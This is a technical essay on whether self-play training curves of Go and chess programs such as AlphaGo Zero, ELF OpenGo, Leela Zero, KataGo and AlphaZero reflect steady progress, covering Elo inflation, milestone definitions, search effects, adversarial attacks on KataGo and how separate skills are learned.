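For Nash averaging, Tian and colleagues took checkpoints spaced 50,000 minibatches apart and played every pair against each other. The resulting curve fell between 300,000 and 400,000 minibatches, a decline that did not appear in self-play Elo. The decline covered 100 saved checkpoints and, at the run's average pace, lasted about a day, which is much too long for the curve to count as smooth under the previous section's definition. The learning rate was constant at the time, so a cut can't have caused the fall. But the evidence for the fall comes from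 about three networks, because only one checkpoint was tested every 50,000 minibatches.

Progress looked less steady in matches against three fixed opponents, all versions of an earlier ELF OpenGo model. One was about as strong as an advanced amateur, another was about as strong as a typical professional, and the third was the prototype, which had beaten top professionals 20–0. The win rate against each rose over the run as a whole but varied widely from checkpoint to checkpoint, even against the weaker two. Some of that variation must be chance in the matches, but Tian and colleagues treat most of it as real variation in strength.

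They were surprised that lower learning rates did not reduce the variation, since smaller steps should change the network less from one checkpoint to the next. They also continued training to 2 million minibatches at a learning rate of 0.00001, but the model hardly improved and training became unstable. They suspect that the self-play games had become too similar because nearly identical networks had generated them.

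The run matched the prototype's strength after roughly 1 million minibatches. By the end it won 60% of its games against the prototype, a lead of 70 Elo points, so the last third of the run brought only a modest gain against this opponent. Based on the win rates, Tian and colleagues think that half as many minibatches at each learning rate might have given similar strength.

After comparing checkpoints in pairs, they chose the one at 1.29 million minibatches as their final model instead of the one at the end of the run. They put it about 150 points above the prototype, which corresponds to a score of 70%. Since strength varied so much, this checkpoint may well have been better than the last one. It may also have been lucky in the comparisons, since choosing the best of many noisy results favours lucky checkpoints, as a gate does. Facebook AI (2019) released 1,500 intermediate models from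 the run along with the 20 million games, so anyone can look into this.

### Leela Zero's public curve

According to Leela Zero's project page, recomputing AlphaGo Zero's network would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware. So the project used volunteers' computers to play games and upload them to a central server. The project started with a small network and moved to larger ones in stages. Its public graph set random play at 0 and added the measured gain of each promoted network.

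By August 2018, Leela Zero's self-play rating had passed 12,000. In a forum thread that year, *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, the user chut asked how this could be when AlphaGo Master's rating was below 5,000. Leela Zero's rating later reached 15,000. In another discussion, *How strong is leela zero actually?*, someone guessed that Leela Zero was about as strong as AlphaGo Master and explained that the two scales weren't comparable because DeepMind had tied its scale to other programs.

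The Leela Zero user Vargo measured the inflation in *LZ's progression*, which lists eleven promotions between 22 April and 14 May 2018. Multiplying the odds from the promotion matches gives the newest network an expected score of 93% against the one before the first promotion, a lead of 456 Elo points. When Vargo played the two against each other, the newer one won 78–22, a lead of 220 points. A 100-game match is a small sample, but even a score of 86%, at the upper end of the margin of error, would be a lead of only 315 points.

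ELF OpenGo provided a better yardstick. In May 2018 the Leela Zero project began testing its new networks against ELF v0, the first network that Facebook released. After each match, the site rated ELF v0 by adding its lead to Leela Zero's current rating. ELF v0 never changed, so its rating should have stayed the same apart from noise. Uberdude collected these results in chut's thread:

| Date in 2018 | Leela Zero network | Leela Zero's rating | ELF v0's win rate | ELF v0's rating |
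|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 130 or 131 | 10,730 | 93% | 11,198 |
| 5 May | 136 | 10,959 | 94% | 11,444 |
| 20 May | 141 | 11,185 | 90% | 11,560 |
| 29 July | 157 (15 blocks) | 11,806 | 72.5% | 11,974 |
| 30 July | 159 (20 blocks) | 11,844 | 79.5% | 12,080 |
| 25 August | 172 (20 blocks) | 12,236 | 69.7% | 12,382 |

Between 4 May and 30 July, Leela Zero gained 1,114 points on its own graph, and the unchanged ELF v0 gained 882. Uberdude subtracted ELF v0's gain from Leela Zero's to get a real gain of 232 points, which means the graph was inflated about fivefold. The August result gives nearly the same factor.

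The table also covers the switch from 15-block to 20-block networks at the end of July, made after the 15-block networks had stopped improving. Leela Zero's self-play rating rose by 38 points from network 157 to network 159, but ELF v0's win rate against it rose from 72.5% to 79.5%, which means Leela Zero had become almost 70 points weaker against this opponent. If the matches had about 400 games each, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in fifty. By 25 August the self-play rating was 430 points above network 157's, but ELF v0's lead was only about 20 points smaller than it had been against network 157. The rating suggested a month of rapid progress, but Leela Zero had spent most of that month catching up with the old network.

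From about May 2018, Leela Zero also trained on games that ELF OpenGo's network had played, so its later curve doesn't show what self-play alone would have achieved. The user jokkebk noticed that Leela Zero gained 150 points in a few days around the change, while ELF v0's win rate went from 93% to 94%. This might have been chance. The user also suggested that the networks were adapting to a new setting introduced at the same time, or that as Leela Zero's style became more like ELF's, it won fewer of the games that a different style might have won.

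The inflation continued in 2019. A post in *LZ's progression* (2019) links to extensive tests that found a true gain of about 5 Elo per network since number 174. Passing a 55% gate would have added about 35 Elo per network to the self-play rating. Another post lists two results for the same pair of networks, a pass at 390–318 and a fail at 498–425. If the second result is the same match continued, the candidate passed during a lucky stretch and then split the next 215 games 108–107 with its opponent.

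Outside matches don't give a single answer either, because their results depend on the conditions. According to *LZ's progression*, when both networks searched the same number of positions, one tester found Leela Zero's generally stronger than ELF v2, a later Facebook network, except in very long searches. With equal thinking time, ELF v2 was ahead because its smaller network ran faster.

Leela Chess Zero, the sister project for chess, had no gate, and faults in training showed up in its public graph. The project's *Large Elo fluctuations starting from ID253* (2018) describes how the developers investigated large rating swings that spring. Their main theory was oversampling, which means training too often on the same positions, and as a stopgap they reduced the weight of the value term in the loss. Self-play ratings can thus show that something is seriously wrong, even though they measure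 progress poorly. The project's FAQ says that self-play tends to exaggerate gains.

In November 2018 the user MathAndreas (2018) proposed testing every new chess network against a fixed reference network, whose own rating would come from matches with conventional engines and older reference networks. The project would choose a new reference only when the gap between the reference and the new networks became too wide, which would replace a long chain of small rating steps with a few well-measured ones.

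### Whether DeepMind's curves could hide similar dips

Whether a rising self-play rating reflects real improvement depends on how DeepMind computed its ratings. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues held a tournament between checkpoints from different stages of training. They included one outside program, the reference opponent for that game, and fixed its rating at a published value. They then used BayesElo to fit ratings to all the results together. For AlphaGo Zero, they used evaluation games at 0.4 seconds per move, the same time as in the gating matches, so the two sets of games may overlap.

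Dips could have gone unnoticed. ELF OpenGo's self-play Elo also rose steadily while other measures showed reversals, so a smooth self-play curve is weak evidence of steady progress. In AlphaZero's tournament, all but one of the players came from the same run and probably shared many weaknesses. Balduzzi and colleagues also show that an Elo fit only has to match each player's total score, so very different patterns of wins and losses can produce the same ratings. A checkpoint that had started losing to one older version but won more often against another could keep the same rating.

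The outside program does little to solve this, because it mainly sets the height of the curve, and even the height can be unreliable. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimates the rating of one version of AlphaZero on a scale for human professionals by linking it to different players of known strength. The estimate is 3,174, 3,419 or 3,813, depending on which player is used.

On the other hand, a tournament is better at revealing a decline than a chain of matches between successive checkpoints. If the checkpoints in it came from widely separated stages of the run, one that had got worse would have lost games to older ones, and its rating would have dropped. ELF OpenGo's decline showed up in a tournament like this. Tian and colleagues had changed both the choice of games and the rating formula, and the wider choice of games may have mattered more than the new formula, Nash averaging.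 An ordinary Elo fit to the same results might well have shown the decline too. This argument is much weaker if DeepMind mostly paired neighbouring checkpoints.

DeepMind's match results also rule out inflation as large as Leela Zero's. By the end of the three-day run, AlphaGo Zero's curve was about 600 points above AlphaGo Lee, which implies an expected score of 97%. With fivefold inflation, the real lead would have been about 120 points and the expected score about 67%. AlphaGo Zero won the match 100–0. The match allowed far more thinking time than the games behind the curve, but that is unlikely to account for such a large difference. However, the match tested only the end of the run, and a program could have lost ground for a day in the middle and still won by that score.

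Differences in the training data don't settle whether similar games caused ELF OpenGo's instability. If they did, a run with more games per training step should be steadier. ELF OpenGo trained on about 150 positions per game, far more than AlphaZero's 2018 Go run, which fits that explanation. But the run in the AlphaZero preprint used almost as many, and its published curve looks as smooth as the 2018 run's.

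The theory of Czarnecki and colleagues suggests that cycles become rarer as a program approaches perfect play, which would make the later parts of DeepMind's curves more reliable than the middle. But ELF OpenGo's results still varied widely after it had matched a prototype that beat top professionals, so even a superhuman program may not improve steadily. The overall rise in DeepMind's curves is well supported, but the published plots could easily be missing dips of up to about 100 points, lasting as long as a day in the longer runs.

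## What counts as passing a superhuman milestone

Even when a training curve rises steadily, the date it passes a milestone depends on how the milestone is defined. The definition must specify the opponent, each side's thinking time, and the score that counts as passing. DeepMind's milestones use an even score, because a curve crosses an opponent's line when the two ratings are equal.

### From ratings to win rates

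By the Elo formula, a player who scores 10% against an opponent is about 382 points weaker, and one who scores 90% is stronger by the same margin. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes about 763 points, and going from 5% to 95% takes about 1,023. Even if the rating rises in a straight line, the win rate follows an S-shaped curve.

The faster a program's rating rises, the less time it takes to go from a 10% to a 90% win rate. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run gained a little over 100 Elo points an hour in its first half and about 17 an hour in its second. At 100 points an hour, going from 10% to 90% takes 7.6 hours and going from 5% to 95% takes 10. At 17 points an hour, these take 45 and 60 hours. About 74 of DeepMind's checkpoints would fall between 10% and 90% at the faster rate and about 440 at the slower one.

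The run matched AlphaGo Lee at 36 hours. The average slopes before and after that point imply that it scored 10% against AlphaGo Lee at hour 32 and 90% at hour 58. The true slope near the crossing was probably between the two averages, so the run would have reached 10% somewhat before hour 32 and 90% before hour 58. Requiring a 90% score instead of an even one could still have delayed the milestone by most of a day in a three-day run.

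If passing a milestone required scoring 90% against an opponent, the programs would have missed some milestones. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, one game short of 90%. AlphaZero never came near 90% against Stockfish, because most of their games were draws.

People also judge programs by matches, which makes the change look more abrupt. The table gives the rating lead needed for a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of passing each of three tests, assuming that games are independent and never drawn.

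| Test | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Time from 10% to 90% at 100 points an hour | At 17 points an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win one game | −382 | 0 | +382 | 7.6 hours | 45 hours |
| Win at least three games of five | −194 | 0 | +194 | 3.9 hours | 23 hours |
| Win all of twenty games | +365 | +581 | +911 | 5.5 hours | 32 hours |

Compared with a single game, a five-game match, the length of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, halves the time over which passing goes from unlikely to likely. Requiring twenty straight wins also shortens that time, but it raises the rating needed for an even chance of passing by 581 Elo points. At the slower rate of improvement, gaining those points takes another 34 hours.

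### The metric argument

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes a similar argument that when abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger language models, the scoring often produces the jump. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right independently with probability p. The chance of a fully correct answer is p⁵, which rises from 3% to 59% as p goes from 0.5 to 0.9. If each correct digit earns partial credit, the same progress looks gradual. The twenty-game test in the table works the same way, with games in place of digits.

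Jason Wei, who had helped to popularise the idea of emergent abilities, replied in 2023 that people often care about whether an answer is fully correct. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed near chance until a model's training loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous metrics. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks the runs split into successes and failures, and the share of successes changed gradually with scale. A jump between two individual runs can therefore be real even when the probability of success changes smoothly.

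The metric argument fits the Go curves better than it fits some of the language results, because DeepMind's Elo plots show no unexplained jump. Wei's reply also applies to Go, since a professional player cares about winning, and the chance of winning does change quickly. The 2025 result matters here too, because each of DeepMind's curves comes from a single run.

### The effect of search at play

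A checkpoint's strength also depends on how much it searches before each move. AlphaGo Zero's final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. By the Elo formula, the network would win about 2% of its games against AlphaGo Lee without search, and lose about one game in 4,000 with it.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, estimates KataGo's strength on a rating scale for human professionals, using the strongest network available when they ran their main experiments. Without search, the network's estimated rating is about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. With 8 simulations per move, the estimate is 3,063, which would place it among the top 500 players in the world. They call the network superhuman beyond 128 simulations and estimate its rating at 4,500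 with 512, over 600 points above the top-ranked human.

Results from an online Go server give a rough check on the lowest of these ratings. A slightly older KataGo network, playing there without search, ranked about level with a top-100 European player. But people can play a bot repeatedly and learn how it plays, so the ranking may understate its strength against someone new to it.

Networks differ in how much search they need to pass the best humans. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put the threshold at 64 simulations for a KataGo network from December 2023. They also trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's, and estimated that it needed 32,768 simulations to reach the level of the best humans.

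ELF OpenGo gained about 200 rating points for each doubling of its simulations, but White benefited more than Black. When Tian and colleagues gave one side twice as many simulations as the other, the side with more won 80–90% of games as White but only 55–75% as Black. At the largest search sizes, doubling gave Black almost no advantage. Tian and colleagues suggest that the 7.5 points White receives for moving second may be a considerable advantage at this level.

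More search can therefore make a run pass a milestone earlier, even if training stays the same. DeepMind plotted the three-day run with 0.4 seconds of thinking time per move. Five seconds would allow 12.5 times as many simulations, or 3.6 doublings, which would add about 730 Elo points at ELF OpenGo's rate of gain per doubling. If training adds 100 points an hour, the run would reach a fixed rating about seven hours earlier. This estimate assumes that half-trained networks gain as much from search as finished ones. Wang and colleagues' work on KataGo supports this assumption, since they found similar gains from search in networks of very different strength.

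When a program passes a milestone also depends on the hardware used. In the 100–0 match, AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with 4 of Google's TPU chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 spread over many machines. On equal hardware, AlphaGo Zero would have passed the milestone even earlier.

### Programs and people as opponents

AlphaGo Lee is a convenient opponent because it had beaten Lee Sedol, but its 4–1 result is weak evidence of superhuman strength. A program with only a 28% chance of winning each game could have produced it. AlphaGo Master's 60–0 record against leading professionals is much stronger evidence, since it implies a win rate of at least 94% under the conditions of those online games. If the milestone is matching AlphaGo Master, the three-day run never reached it, finishing some 500 points short. In DeepMind's published timeline, the 40-day run matched AlphaGo Master after 21 days,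 two days earlier than the estimate from the Reddit discussion.

In chess, AlphaZero was measured against Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any human. The chess computer Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in 1997, and Tian and colleagues note that Stockfish is decisively superhuman on ordinary hardware. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, which made it the strongest chess program. It must have passed the best human players some time earlier, probably on the steep part of its curve.

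The most direct test is to play against people. Facebook invited four professionals from the world's top 30 to play ELF OpenGo: Kim Ji-seok (ranked third), Shin Jin-seo (fifth), Park Yeonghun (23rd) and Choi Cheolhan (30th). Each played five games, and ELF OpenGo won all twenty. The professionals had no time limit and received a fee, plus a significant bonus if they won. ELF OpenGo ran on a single GPU with up to 50 seconds per move, enough for about 80,000 simulations, and could not search during its opponent's turn. Most games lasted three to four hours. ELF OpenGo's estimate of its chances of winning sometimes dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses in its play, but the professionals could not keep the advantage.

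The April 2018 prototype played these matches, not a checkpoint from the main run. Its developers had changed the code during training, so nobody could reproduce it. The evidence that the main run became superhuman is indirect, since it rests on beating the prototype. Tian and colleagues say the run became superhuman in 9 days. It drew level with the prototype after roughly 1 million of its 1.5 million minibatches, which would be nearly day 11 at a steady pace. Either the pace varied or the 9-day figure uses a looser standard than matching the prototype.

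Twenty wins out of twenty imply a true win rate of at least 83%, using the usual 95% confidence interval. The estimates of KataGo's strength depend on this record. Wang and colleagues assume that the prototype, with 80,000 simulations, would beat the world's top-ranked player at least 90% of the time, which puts it about 400 points above the player's 3,845. They add 150 points for ELF OpenGo's final model and treat the strongest network in the original KataGo paper as its equal. They then subtract 834 points for reducing that network's search to 1,600 simulations, and another 823 because the newer KataGo network, playing without search, won only 27 of 3,200 games against it. This gives the rating of 2,738 for the newer network without search.

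If the true win rate were 83% instead of 90%, every rating in this chain would fall by about 120 points, which would barely affect the conclusion about KataGo at 512 simulations. It matters more for the prototype, which played the match only with very deep search. The same 834-point reduction would put the prototype at about 3,410 with 1,600 simulations, well below the best human. This figure is a minimum, since a much stronger program would also have won 20–0, but the match doesn't show that the prototype was superhuman with the amount of search used in most of Facebook's other tests.

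Handicap games can measure how far ahead of people a program is. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, then ranked first in the world, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start in each. A Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), estimates that this handicap is worth about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game plus 30-second overtime periods, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game and won the other two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026) describes the second game as the first official win by a professional over KataGo.

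Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), people in the Go world thought before the match that even one win for Shin would be a success. Shin won by protecting the early lead and avoiding fights. In the second game, Shin chose the flying dagger opening, which settles a large part of the board early and leaves less room for a comeback.

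### Adversarial policies

A program can beat every professional in ordinary play and still lose to a weak player who knows how to exploit a specific flaw. Wang and colleagues found such flaws in KataGo by training another program, called an adversarial policy, to beat it. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When its tree search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply, so it could plan for the moves KataGo was likely to make, including mistakes. Wang and colleagues started with older KataGo checkpoints, moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved, and then gave KataGo more search.

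Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The trick depended on details of the scoring rules. After Wang and colleagues added a rule limiting when KataGo could pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

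They then trained a second adversary against the protected version, using 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it found a more serious weakness. The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often falls only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move. It still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million simulations per move, which can take over an hour per move on high-end home computers.

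Yet human amateurs beat this adversary. Converting its 97% win rate into a rating would put it above 5,100 on the human scale, far ahead of every professional. The results form a cycle like those in the previous section, so a single rating scale can't describe them. They show that a program near the top can still belong to a cycle with much weaker players. This doesn't directly refute the theory of Czarnecki and colleagues that cycles become rarer among strong players, because the adversary is a weak player by any ordinary standard.

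People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player and one of the paper's authors, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. Shin, playing ordinary Go against a later KataGo, needed a two-stone head start to win two of three games.

### Attempts at defence

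KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it recovered much of its success after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences. They attacked KataGo networks that had trained on many more ring positions, ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve, and built the vision transformer to see whether a different network would avoid the problem. The table includes a figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work by the research group FAR.AI.

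| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All these attacks capture a ring of stones, although the shapes differ. The rows don't form a trend, because each attacker trained separately and for a different length of time. Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness in the December 2023 network. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking stones back. This attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations but worked less well against deeper search.

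The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the defender beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, and one newly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, but new attackers keep finding variations that the program handles badly, even when a human player could stop them as easily as the last one. Since the transformer had the same weakness, they suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that plays only against itself gets little practice defending against strategies that neither side would try.

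The problem does not seem to have gone away. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists these attacks among the known imperfections of strong Go programs. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke Jie, who lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves. He described this as exploiting a bug rather than winning on strength. A livestream remark is much weaker evidence than a series of test games, and the last careful measurement we know of was against the May 2024 network.

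Despite these attacks, KataGo is still superhuman in the sense that it beats the best professionals when both sides play ordinary Go. Shin's need for a handicap in 2026 supports this. A stronger meaning of "superhuman" is that no human can find a reliable way to win. The attacks show that KataGo did not meet this standard in 2022, even with far more search than it needed to beat professionals.

The same problem probably affects DeepMind's programs. Wang and colleagues report that an attack by Timbers and colleagues on a private replica of AlphaZero won 90% of games when the replica used no search and 65% when it used 800 simulations. Wang and colleagues estimate that the replica's strength at 800 simulations was between top professional and slightly superhuman.

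A training curve doesn't reveal such weaknesses, because none of the checkpoints being compared can exploit them. More training doesn't steadily remove them. The ring attack that beat the latest KataGo network also worked on one from about a quarter of the way through training, but it transferred poorly to a much earlier and weaker network.

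## Overall strength and separate skills

The ring attacks on KataGo showed that a program can beat every professional and still play some positions badly. An Elo rating reduces all of a program's results to one number, so the training curve can be smooth even if the program learns some skills early, late, abruptly or never.

Suppose that a Go program's rating is the sum of the points it gets from five skills:

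| Skill | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing stones | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Judging territory | 20 | 70 | 120 | 170 | 220 |
| Openings | 0 | 30 | 80 | 50 | 100 |
| Ladders | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Rare endgames | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **200** | **300** | **400** | **500** |

The total rises by 100 points from each checkpoint to the next, so someone who extended the line from the first three would predict the last two exactly. But they would not know that the program was about to learn ladders, that its opening play would get worse for a while, or that it would never learn the rare endgames.

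The example relies on a sudden gain and a loss that happen to fit together. Many small skills can produce a smooth curve without such a coincidence. If a program learns an average of 20 skills an hour, at random moments, and each adds 5 points, its rating rises by an average of 100 points an hour with a standard deviation of about 22. The curve looks smooth even though the program learns each skill instantly. If each skill added 500 points and the program learned one every five hours on average, the curve would look like a staircase. A smooth curve therefore rules out sudden gains only in skills that are each worth many points.

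Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that language models learn in this way, one task at a time and the most common tasks first. Suppose the frequency of the nth most common task is proportional to 1/n². Once a model has learned the first 10 tasks, the rest make up about 6% of all cases, and after the first 100 they make up about 0.6%. The overall error therefore falls smoothly even though the model learns each task abruptly.

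Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, compared this theory with AlphaZero-style programs for four board games, including Connect Four. As the theory predicts, the Connect Four networks were best at evaluating the positions they met most often. But their error grew gradually from common positions to rare ones, with no sharp divide between learned and unlearned positions. Neumann and Gros think this is probably because board positions are not separate tasks.

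They also found a case of forgetting in Oware, a game in which players gradually clear the board. The average error of their largest network fell during training, but its error on early-game positions fell, levelled off and then rose. The average kept falling because the network improved on late-game positions, which matter less since a search can solve most of them anyway. The largest Oware networks played worse than some smaller ones.

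### Ladders

In Go, a player captures stones by occupying all the empty points next to them. A ladder starts when an attacker leaves a stone with only one empty point beside it. The defender extends the stone into a chain with two empty points beside it, and the attacker fills one of them. The players repeat these moves in a zigzag across the board. If the path is clear, the chain reaches the edge and the attacker captures all of it. If one of the defender's stones lies on the path, the chain can connect to it and escape, which leaves the attacker's position full of weaknesses.

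Human beginners can follow a ladder, a capturing sequence in Go, by eye after seeing a few examples, because nearly every move is forced. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only "much later in training" than other parts of the game. They don't give the hour or any error rates, so it is unclear whether this happened before or after the program overtook AlphaGo Lee.

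To measure the skill in ELF OpenGo, Tian and colleagues collected 100 games with difficult ladders from a server where their prototype had played other programs. They took the decisive position from each game, added its rotations and reflections, and counted how often checkpoints from the main run chose a losing move.

The error rate on ladders fluctuated a great deal, even though all the checkpoints faced the same positions. Ladder play generally improved while the learning rate was constant, but it got worse after each cut in the rate before recovering. The program was still making mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations generally helped but did not eliminate them, although a fourfold increase in search adds about 400 Elo points to the final network's overall rating.

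Tian and colleagues suspect that the cause is the network's inductive bias, meaning the kinds of pattern its design makes easy to learn. ELF OpenGo's network is convolutional, so each layer processes a point on the board using only that point and its immediate neighbours, and information spreads by one point per layer. A 20-block network has about 40 such layers, enough to reach across the board, so distance alone should not be the obstacle. But the network would have to compute the zigzag step by step, and they think it memorises particular situations instead. That would fit the fluctuations, because a network can lose memorised cases more easily than a general rule. They did not test this explanation by training a different kind of network.

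The prototype beat the professionals 20–0 despite playing ladders poorly, but Tian and colleagues name ladders as one of the weaknesses that caused sudden drops in its estimated chance of winning during those games.

### Agreement with professional moves

A forecaster could also follow training by checking how often the network's top move matches the one a professional played. Tian and colleagues checked this on 1,000 professional games from 2011 to 2015. Agreement levelled off at about 46% after some 125,000 minibatches, a twelfth of the way through the run, but the network needed roughly 1 million minibatches to match the prototype. A forecaster who measured progress by agreement with professionals would have concluded on the second day that learning was over.

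DeepMind's results also show that agreement with professional players' moves can be a poor guide to strength. On another set of professional games, AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0% of moves after the three-day run. The larger network from the 40-day run predicted only slightly more, 51.3%, although the program was hundreds of Elo points stronger. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the three-day size to imitate human players. It predicted 54.3% of the moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting from random play.

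Accuracy at predicting the winners of the professional games was also a poor guide to overall strength. AlphaGo Zero's prediction error was 0.177 after three days of training and 0.180 after 40 days, on a scale where calling every game even gives 0.25. A stronger network may judge positions more accurately without predicting results any better, because the result also depends on mistakes the human players make later.

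### The order of learning within a game

Tian and colleagues expected ELF OpenGo to learn the end of the game first. At the start of training, the search can distinguish good moves from bad only near the end, where it can reach the final score. Once the network has learned to evaluate those positions, the search can use the evaluations to judge positions a few moves earlier, and learning continues backward in this way to the opening.

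Tian and colleagues tested this by comparing the network's choices with those of the prototype and of professionals in three parts of the game. Agreement on moves 1–60 lagged behind, while agreement on moves 61–120 and 121–180 improved at almost the same rate. They attribute the lag to early overfitting, in which the network learned its limited training games too closely. They suggest that the network quickly learns the easy positions from every part of the game and then works on the hard ones. Lower agreement in the opening also does not necessarily mean weaker play, because there are often several good moves.

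AlphaGo Zero's openings changed throughout the three-day run. Silver and colleagues recorded which joseki, or standard corner sequences, it played during self-play. They also published three games from different stages:

| Hour | What AlphaGo Zero was playing |
|---|---|
| 3 | A game focused on capturing stones, as a human beginner might play |
| 10 | Its most frequent corner sequence included a weak move |
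| 19 | A game that showed a basic grasp of territory, influence and which groups of stones can survive |
| 47 | Its most frequent corner sequence was the 3-3 invasion, also common among professionals |
| Later | It came to prefer a new variation of that sequence |
| 70 | A balanced game with several battles, decided by half a point |

The 3-3 invasion is an attempt to take a corner by playing on the point that is on the third line from both edges of the corner. Plaat writes that the progression reminds human players of discovering these sequences themselves. The resemblance is only partial, because a human who knew professional corner play would have learned ladders long before. The descriptions at 3, 19 and 70 hours are each based on one game.

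AlphaGo Zero was still revising basic parts of its opening play after it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which it had done by hour 47. None of these changes produced a visible jump in the strength curve.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero's checkpoints

The most detailed record of skills during training comes from *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues at DeepMind and Google Brain. They trained AlphaZero on chess for 1 million steps and looked inside its checkpoints for concepts that human players use. Some concepts, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), came from Stockfish 8's evaluation function. The researchers added 116 more, including forks and pins.

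Their main method was probing. They ran positions from human games through a checkpoint's network and recorded the 16,384 numbers, called activations, that came out of each of its 20 blocks. For each concept, they then fitted a formula that estimates its value from the activations:

estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here each z is an activation, each w is a weight and b is a constant. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero, so the formula relies on only a few activations. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the sum into a probability. If the formula works on new positions, the block contains information about the concept in an easily readable form. McGrath and colleagues repeated this for every block and many checkpoints. As controls, they fitted the same kind of formula to the raw board and to random numbers.

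Probes began to detect many concepts at around 32,000 steps. The accuracy of probes for Stockfish's overall score was very low early on, rose substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. McGrath and colleagues also examined which concepts best predicted AlphaZero's own evaluations. Material, the value of the pieces on the board, began to predict them at 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000, and control of space came late.

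The program's opening moves changed at about the same time. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the network's probability for the four most familiar replies to the king's pawn opening rose from about 20% to 80%. The network adopted the king's pawn opening itself within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. A cut in the learning rate can't have caused this change, because the rate stayed constant for the first 100,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues also rule out the random games from the start of training as the cause, because AlphaZero had replaced them long before. They note that the timing would shift if the program updated its self-play network more or less often.

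How sudden this was depends on the scale. The period from 25,000 to 60,000 steps is only 3.5% of the run, but the program's total training more than doubled during it. The program was also getting much stronger. In test matches, the checkpoint at 64,000 steps was about 350 Elo points above the one at 32,000, a gain of roughly 11 points per 1,000 steps. The checkpoint at 128,000 was about 140 points above the one at 64,000, a gain of roughly 2 points per 1,000 steps.

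Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, studied games between these checkpoints without having seen the other results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude understanding of material, and that the later versions differed most in judging attacks on the king. He also had the impression that the program learned tactics before long-term positional play.

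To test that impression, the researchers had each pair of checkpoints play 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from positional ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, play improved by 365 Elo points in tactical openings and 343 in positional ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it improved by 152 and 123 points. The first difference is small enough to be chance. Both differences may also be partly due to draws, which were more common in the positional openings and compress Elo differences. McGrath and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial.

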